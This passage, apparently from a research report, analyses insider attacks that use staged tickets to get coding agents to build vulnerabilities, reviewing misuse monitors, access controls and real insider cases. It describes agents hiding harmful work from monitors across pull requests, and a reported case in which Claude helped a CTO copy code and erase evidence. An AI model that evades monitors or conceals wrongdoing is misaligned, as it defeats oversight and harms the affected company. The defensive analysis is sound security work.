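If the evidence of harm lies in a combination of tickets, a monitor has to consider several at once. The simplest approach is a sequential monitor, an AI model that reads the requests in order and judges after each one whether the requests so far are harmful in combination. Steinberg and Gal report that sequential monitors developed by Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) detect about 93% of decomposition attacks, but Steinberg and Gal did not test such monitors on their own staged tickets.

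*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on conversations built from the same group's attack data. The monitor ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one 96% of the time. When set to wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, it caught 95.6% of the harmful ones.

The monitor's timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues defined a window from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the attack. The monitor's first alarm fell inside this window in only 16.6% of harmful conversations and usually came too early, sometimes over preparatory steps that were harmless by themselves. The best monitor they tried raised its first alarm inside the window in 49.5% of harmful conversations. Monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request and did nothing wrong.

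A late alarm would be less of a problem for a software team than for someone whose data an attacker has already copied, because the team can still stop a release. An early alarm would be harder to act on, because the first two staged tickets have produced nothing harmful. A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large backlog in which malicious tickets are rare. One AI model wrote all the agents' responses in these conversations, so performance on real work could differ.

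The same paper describes related work by Hills and colleagues (2026) that is closer to software teams' situation. In their experiments, an agent with a secret goal spread harmful work across several pull requests. Monitors that saw more history still missed it, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it. But the agent was malicious, so its work may have contained clues that a deceived agent's work would not.

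Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a record for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, an AI model marks which of these components the AI's output supplied, and Magnet adds them to that user's record. It raises an alarm when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. Repeated and irrelevant sessions add nothing to the record, so an attacker cannot hide the components by flooding the record with other material.

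On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72.0%. Isak and Dressman also repeated one session's messages up to 25 times to crowd out the rest of the evidence. The third detector's rate fell from 59% to 43% on a separate sample of attacks, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%. The experiments cover only two kinds of harm and assume that the attacker uses one account. Magnet also cannot recognise an attack whose components no expert has listed.

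Liao and colleagues instead trained a small model to search past requests for ones that may share the new request's underlying goal, even when the wording and subject differ. A second model then judges the new request together with the matches. One version of this second model detected 49.5% of harmful goals when given one related request and 76.5% when given five, and about nine in ten of its alarms were still correct.

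In a collection of 50,000 messages from real users, the top match served the same goal in 95.7% of searches. This fell to 77.2% after Liao and colleagues added similar requests with different goals. They warn that the method requires an AI company to keep and search private conversations, could block innocent users because of unrelated past questions, and misses requests spread across accounts.

None of these researchers tested their monitors on tickets, but a team could adapt each method. A sequential monitor could read one author's tickets in order. The tests used attacks whose harmful goal becomes apparent by the end, but the three staged tickets can look like ordinary product work even when read together, so the monitor would probably have to read the resulting code too.

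Magnet would need to keep its records by ticket author. If the AI company sees only the team's shared agent account, the team would have to pass on the author's name. Magnet's records also never shrink, so a product manager who has requested hundreds of ordinary features would eventually accumulate many of the components of some vulnerability. The team would therefore need to check whether those components still exist in the code and connect to each other.

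Retrieval may be the most useful of the three, because it could find related tickets so that a reviewer can examine them as one change, including tickets the attacker deliberately left unlinked. It would intrude less on privacy than it would at an AI company, since the team already keeps its tickets under their authors' names. But tickets for a single product often resemble each other, and retrieval was less accurate when items were similar.

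### Controlling who can give the agent work

The attacker must be able to write tickets that an agent will carry out. A team can make that access harder to steal by requiring multi-factor login, meaning a second proof of identity as well as a password. A 2024 draft of SLSA's source requirements recommended this because it makes accounts harder to compromise and records of who changed what more reliable. The ticket tracker needs the same protection as the code repository because a ticket can lead to a code change. The drawbacks are modest, mainly lost devices and some inconvenience, but strong login doesn't protect against a malicious employee.

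Limiting write access reduces the number of employees who could attempt the attack, but limiting it for the whole backlog would make it harder for support staff to report problems. A team can mostly avoid this by letting many people write tickets but only a few assign them to an agent, and by turning off any feature that starts the agent automatically. This limit achieves little unless the people who assign tickets read them first.

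This approach agrees with the principle of "least agency" in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks from the nonprofit group OWASP. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The list, which OWASP (2025) announced in December, includes a category for attacks that hijack an agent's goal, with hidden prompts as an example. Staged tickets contain no hidden prompts, so a defence that looks only for hidden prompts would miss them.

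Teams also have to end people's access when they leave, since CISA still counts people who have left as insiders. Closing an account does not remove its owner's tickets from the backlog, so someone should reread that person's open tickets before an agent receives them. This could take a long time if the backlog is long.

### A second approval and a review of the whole feature

A team could require a second person to approve tickets that affect security. The current version of SLSA's *Source* requirements has a similar rule for code. At Level 4, the highest level, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch. This is meant to prevent one person from making changes that go against the organisation's intent. The rule does not cover tickets, so one person can still define the intent that both reviewers use to judge the code.

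If each ticket needed a second person's approval, an attacker with one account could no longer send work to the agent on their own. The approver could still be deceived, because a single staged ticket looks no more suspicious to a person than to an AI system. Approval is most useful if the approver knows the product and asks why it needs the requested design.

The team also needs a way to decide which tickets affect security. It cannot rely on a ticket's title or label, because the attacker writes them. It would be better to check which code the agent is about to change. If that code controls logins or permissions, for example, the agent could pause until someone approves the ticket. Every pause delays the work, and if pauses are frequent, people may start approving tickets without reading them.

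A security review of the whole feature can catch harm that appears only in the combined result. The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supports such reviews. Under version 1.1, a qualified person who did not take part in the design, an automated check, or both should review the design against the software's security requirements. NIST lists that version, from February 2022, as final, and published a draft of *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) in December 2025.

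A team could review a feature's planned changes together before an agent builds them all, whereas a reviewer of a cumulative diff sees them only afterwards. The team would have to repeat the review whenever new work extended the feature, because an attacker could add the last ticket months later. These reviews need people who understand both security and the product, so most teams could do them only for sensitive features. An attacker might also evade them by dividing the work between features that different people review.

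### Records and limits on the agent's access

Linking each ticket to the agent session, the pull request and the release helps a company find an attacker's other tickets and the customers who received the affected code, but it does not remove any of the conditions the attack depends on. SLSA's working draft describes how a reliable history lets an organisation attribute changes to the people or systems that made them.

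According to TechRepublic's account of the OWASP list, many agents inherit credentials from a person or another system, which makes it harder to establish who did what. Giving the agent its own identity would help, provided the record also names the people who wrote and assigned the ticket. The team should keep the ticket's text exactly as the agent received it, because someone may edit the ticket later. Session transcripts can contain passwords and customer data, so the company has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

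Restricting what an agent can reach can confine the damage from a malicious ticket to the product itself, but it also makes agents less successful at ordinary tasks and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 89 ordinary command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under two security policies. Under the stricter policy, agents could connect only to approved network addresses, write only to certain folders and run only as an ordinary user. Each agent's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven of the tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

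## Has it happened, and how much does a coding agent add for an insider?

No confirmed case of a ticket author using a coding agent in this way appears to be public as of early December 2026. News reports, court announcements and AI companies' threat reports describe insiders who sabotaged software by hand, insiders who used AI to steal, and outsiders who used AI to break in. Steinberg and Gal call the threat "exploitable today by motivated adversaries with backlog write access", but they are judging what attackers could do and report no real attack.

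### Why a real case could go unrecognised

A company that found such a vulnerability would probably record it as a bug. Each ticket would have an ordinary product reason, and the flaw would look like the accidental ones that agents often introduce. To show that somebody planned it, investigators would need evidence from outside the tickets, such as private messages, a payment, or proof that the ticket author later used the flaw.

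Prosecutions also take years. In the best-documented recent case of software sabotage, the employee planted his code by August 2019 and a jury convicted him in March 2025. Teams only began handing large numbers of tickets to agents in 2025, so a criminal case involving an agent might not have reached a verdict yet.

How reassuring the lack of cases is depends on how often an attack would become public. If N attacks had taken place, and each had an independent chance q of becoming a publicly confirmed case, then

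probability of no public case = (1 − q)^N

If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming a public case (an illustrative figure), ten attacks would leave no public case about 60% of the time. At 50%, that would happen only 0.1% of the time. The true chance is unknown, but it is probably low for an attack that looks so much like a mistake. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

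### The nearest confirmed cases

Davis Lu was a software developer at a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, he began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. His code crashed servers and blocked logins. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. The kill switch activated in September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users worldwide. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in August 2025 a court sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

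Lu had a developer's access and wrote the code himself, years before today's coding agents existed. His intent was also easy to see in the code, because he had named the kill switch after himself and no product needs a feature that locks everyone out when one employee leaves. A vulnerability built from staged tickets would contain no such clue.

Other people have obtained an insider's access by fraud. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how North Korean IT workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 people to pose as US residents and get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. The scheme brought in more than $5 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) explains that the companies sent laptops to people they believed were new employees. Accomplices in the United States received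 the laptops at "laptop farms" and gave the North Korean workers remote access to the machines. Two of the accomplices received sentences of 108 and 92 months.

There have been several such cases. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports a 60-month sentence for a man who sold stolen identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* announces the seventh and eighth sentences of US "laptop farmers" in five months.

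These convictions are for fraud, and they do not show that any of the workers planted vulnerabilities. They matter here because someone hired into a remote IT job this way may be able to write tickets, change code or both, and the employer does not know who that person is. The Justice Department's description of the scheme focuses on identities and laptops, not AI. However, Anthropic said in an August 2025 threat report that North Korean workers had used Claude to get technical jobs and to do work they could not have done alone.

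The closest case involving both an insider and a coding agent happened at Float, a four-person company in Copenhagen. 凤凰网's *初创科技公司CTO偷走公司全部代码，帮他干活的AI反手破案* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Float's chief technology officer had Claude copy the company's code to his private account in January 2026. He gave no work-related reason and asked for a way to erase the evidence, and Claude complied. The company fired him in April for an unrelated reason. A co-founder then found about three gigabytes of his conversations with Claude and had another Claude session review them. The former officer admitted copying the code but denied profiting from it. Float has sued him, and the police have searched his home.

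The attacker stole from the company rather than adding harmful code to its product. The officer also told the agent what he wanted, so the AI developer could identify the harmful requests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic said that some of the requests broke its rules, and a newer version of Claude did not comply when staff tried prompts such as the one about erasing evidence. Staged tickets contain no comparable request for a newer model to refuse.

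### How common are insiders and stolen accounts?

Some of the broadest current figures on data breaches come from an annual report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and security firms. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. The cases date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to the full *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

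"Privilege misuse", in which people abuse access they legitimately hold, accounted for 3% of breaches, or roughly 660, down from 7% a year earlier. The security company SpyCloud, in a summary of Verizon's report, puts the share for internal actors of any kind at 12%, down from 18%. That group is much broader because it includes, for example, an employee who leaves sensitive documents in an airline seat pocket. Errors made up another 8% of breaches, so most of the internal cases were probably accidents.

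In Verizon's data, attackers got in by abusing credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 13% of the 19,905 breaches not caused by errors or misuse. That is about 2,600 breaches, roughly four times as many as involved privilege misuse. If the same pattern held for ticket trackers, a company would have more reason to worry about a stolen account than about a malicious product manager, but the figures cover credentials for every kind of system.

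The figures could easily miss a ticket attack. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data, so sabotage like Lu's may not qualify, and neither would a planted vulnerability that nobody had used. If an outsider used one, investigators might record the breach under exploitation of vulnerabilities, now the most common way in, at 31% of breaches. The percentages are shares of known breaches, so they don't measure the chance that a given company has a malicious ticket author. The data also ends before most of the growth in agents' work during 2026.

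Counts of AI misuse have a similar gap. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, and mentions faked identities and malware as their methods. A blog post by jcmunera describes another part of Verizon's report, an analysis of 793 people or groups who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had acted against all of them for breaking its usage policy. A ticket author whose requests all look legitimate would probably not appear in that count.

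"Insider risk" also has a second meaning now, which makes news coverage harder to interpret. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, uses the term for agents that cause harm through their own actions, with no malicious employee involved.

### The argument that agents add little

A sceptic could accept all the experimental results and still doubt that coding agents make insiders more dangerous:

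1. An insider who can write code has simpler ways to do harm than writing tickets.
2. Tickets leave a trail with their author's name on it.
3. People were always open to the same deception, because a dishonest product manager could give the same tickets to human developers.
4. Therefore, coding agents add little to the risk from insiders.

The known cases support the claim about simpler routes. Lu changed his employer's code directly, and Float's technology chief copied code he could already reach. Neither had to trick anyone with a misleading request. But these people were caught and may not be typical of insiders. The claim also covers only people who can already change the code. A support worker or product manager often can't, and neither can an intruder using their account. For them, a ticket may be the only way to influence the product.

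There is also good evidence that digital records help identify insiders. Prosecutors used Lu's internet search history, and Float relied on chat records. Two undecided cases involve similar evidence. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports a lawsuit in which Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleges that a former engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival and ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information. In a federal case, an OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. The complaint cites the engineer's queries to a chatbot and a workplace tool, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026).

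In all four cases, the records are evidence about what the person was trying to do. Staged tickets would show only who requested some ordinary features, and if the account was stolen, they would point to the wrong person. The trail can deter an attacker who expects somebody to find the flaw and recognise it as deliberate. There is no direct evidence on how many attackers it would deter, and working on company equipment did not stop Lu or Float's technology chief.

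The claim that people could always be deceived in the same way has the least evidence. The five outside reviewers in Steinberg and Gal's study mostly found the tickets unsuspicious, which fits the claim. But those reviewers only read the tickets, while a developer who builds a feature spends hours with the code and has more chances to notice a problem.

Even if people can be deceived in the same way, coding agents would still add to the risk if the deception worked more often on them, if more people could attempt it, or if reviewers caught less of the resulting harmful code.

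### What changes when an agent does the work

One reply to the sceptic is that people who cannot write code can now have it written for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* that Claude Code was attracting users who had never written a line of code. Attackers benefit too. Ahmed (2026) describes in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* an attacker who broke into companies with AI's help, though this was not a ticket attack.

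The reply is weaker for ticket authors than for hackers, because a product manager who cannot program has always had a development team to write code. It applies best to small companies that have replaced some of their developers with agents. Even there, the attacker needs to know which combination of features would be dangerous. Steinberg and Gal discarded about half of their candidates, even though they could test on copies of the applications. An attacker who asked a model to help find a dangerous combination would have to reveal the purpose, which gives the model a reason to refuse.

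Code written by an agent may not work, either. According to 凤凰网, Float's technology chief left nearly all his programming to Claude and could hardly understand the result. He had promised one piece of software within three months, and it still did not work after repeated delays. This is a single case that began with 2025 models, and newer agents are more capable.

Another plausible reply is that the agent replaces a human developer who might have asked questions. A developer usually remembers last week's tickets, knows something about the person who wrote them, and can mention an odd request to a colleague. An agent often starts each ticket with no memory of the others, and the agents in MOSAIC-Bench almost never refused. But a developer with a question about a ticket normally asks its author, who here is the attacker and can give an innocent explanation. The developer is a better safeguard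 when they ask somebody else or write the feature safely. Agents sometimes wrote the feature safely in MOSAIC-Bench, and nobody has measured how often people would do so with the same tickets.

The reply with the most evidence is that agents produce so much work that each change gets less review. A study by He and colleagues found this at one company, and many developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said keeping up with reviews had become harder.

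But neither study shows that reviewers have missed more planted vulnerabilities. Weaker review also helps a developer who writes the flaw by hand, so it raises the risk from insiders generally without making tickets more attractive than the simpler routes the sceptic has in mind.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have given the same staged tickets to coding agents and human developers. Steinberg and Gal tested only AI systems as implementers. The Minnesota researchers and Braz and colleagues studied people reviewing code that others had written. Przymus and colleagues had two people read false bug reports, but neither had to make the requested changes.

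Such a study could give both groups the same series on isolated copies of the same applications and run the same exploit at the end. The added risk per attempt would be

(a × mₐ) − (h × mₕ)

Here a and h are the shares of attempts in which agents and humans build the vulnerability, and mₐ and mₕ are the shares of those vulnerabilities that reviewers approve.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that agents build a requested vulnerability 60% of the time and reviewers miss a quarter of the vulnerabilities from either agents or people. If people build it 50% of the time, the attacker succeeds 15% of the time with agents and 12.5% with people. The agent adds only 2.5 percentage points, and the sceptic is largely right that the deception is an old one. If people build it only 20% of the time, the attacker succeeds with them 5% of the time, and replacing them with agents triples the chance of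 success.

The study would need to test both one developer doing all three tickets and three developers doing one each, as can happen on a large team. Comparing these would show how much of any human advantage comes from remembering earlier work. The researchers should also record what developers ask and whom they ask, since this would test the claim that a human implementer is a safeguard.

Cost may be one reason nobody has done this. A study would need about 390 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% at the usual level of statistical significance. At three tickets per attempt, people would have to complete about 1,170 tickets. Detecting a difference between 60% and 30% would take only about 45 attempts in each group, so a small study could still detect a large human advantage.

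Participants would also have to agree to take part without being told which tickets were suspect. Finding that people and agents are equally easy to deceive would not settle the whole dispute, because agents could still increase the risk by producing more code than reviewers can read.
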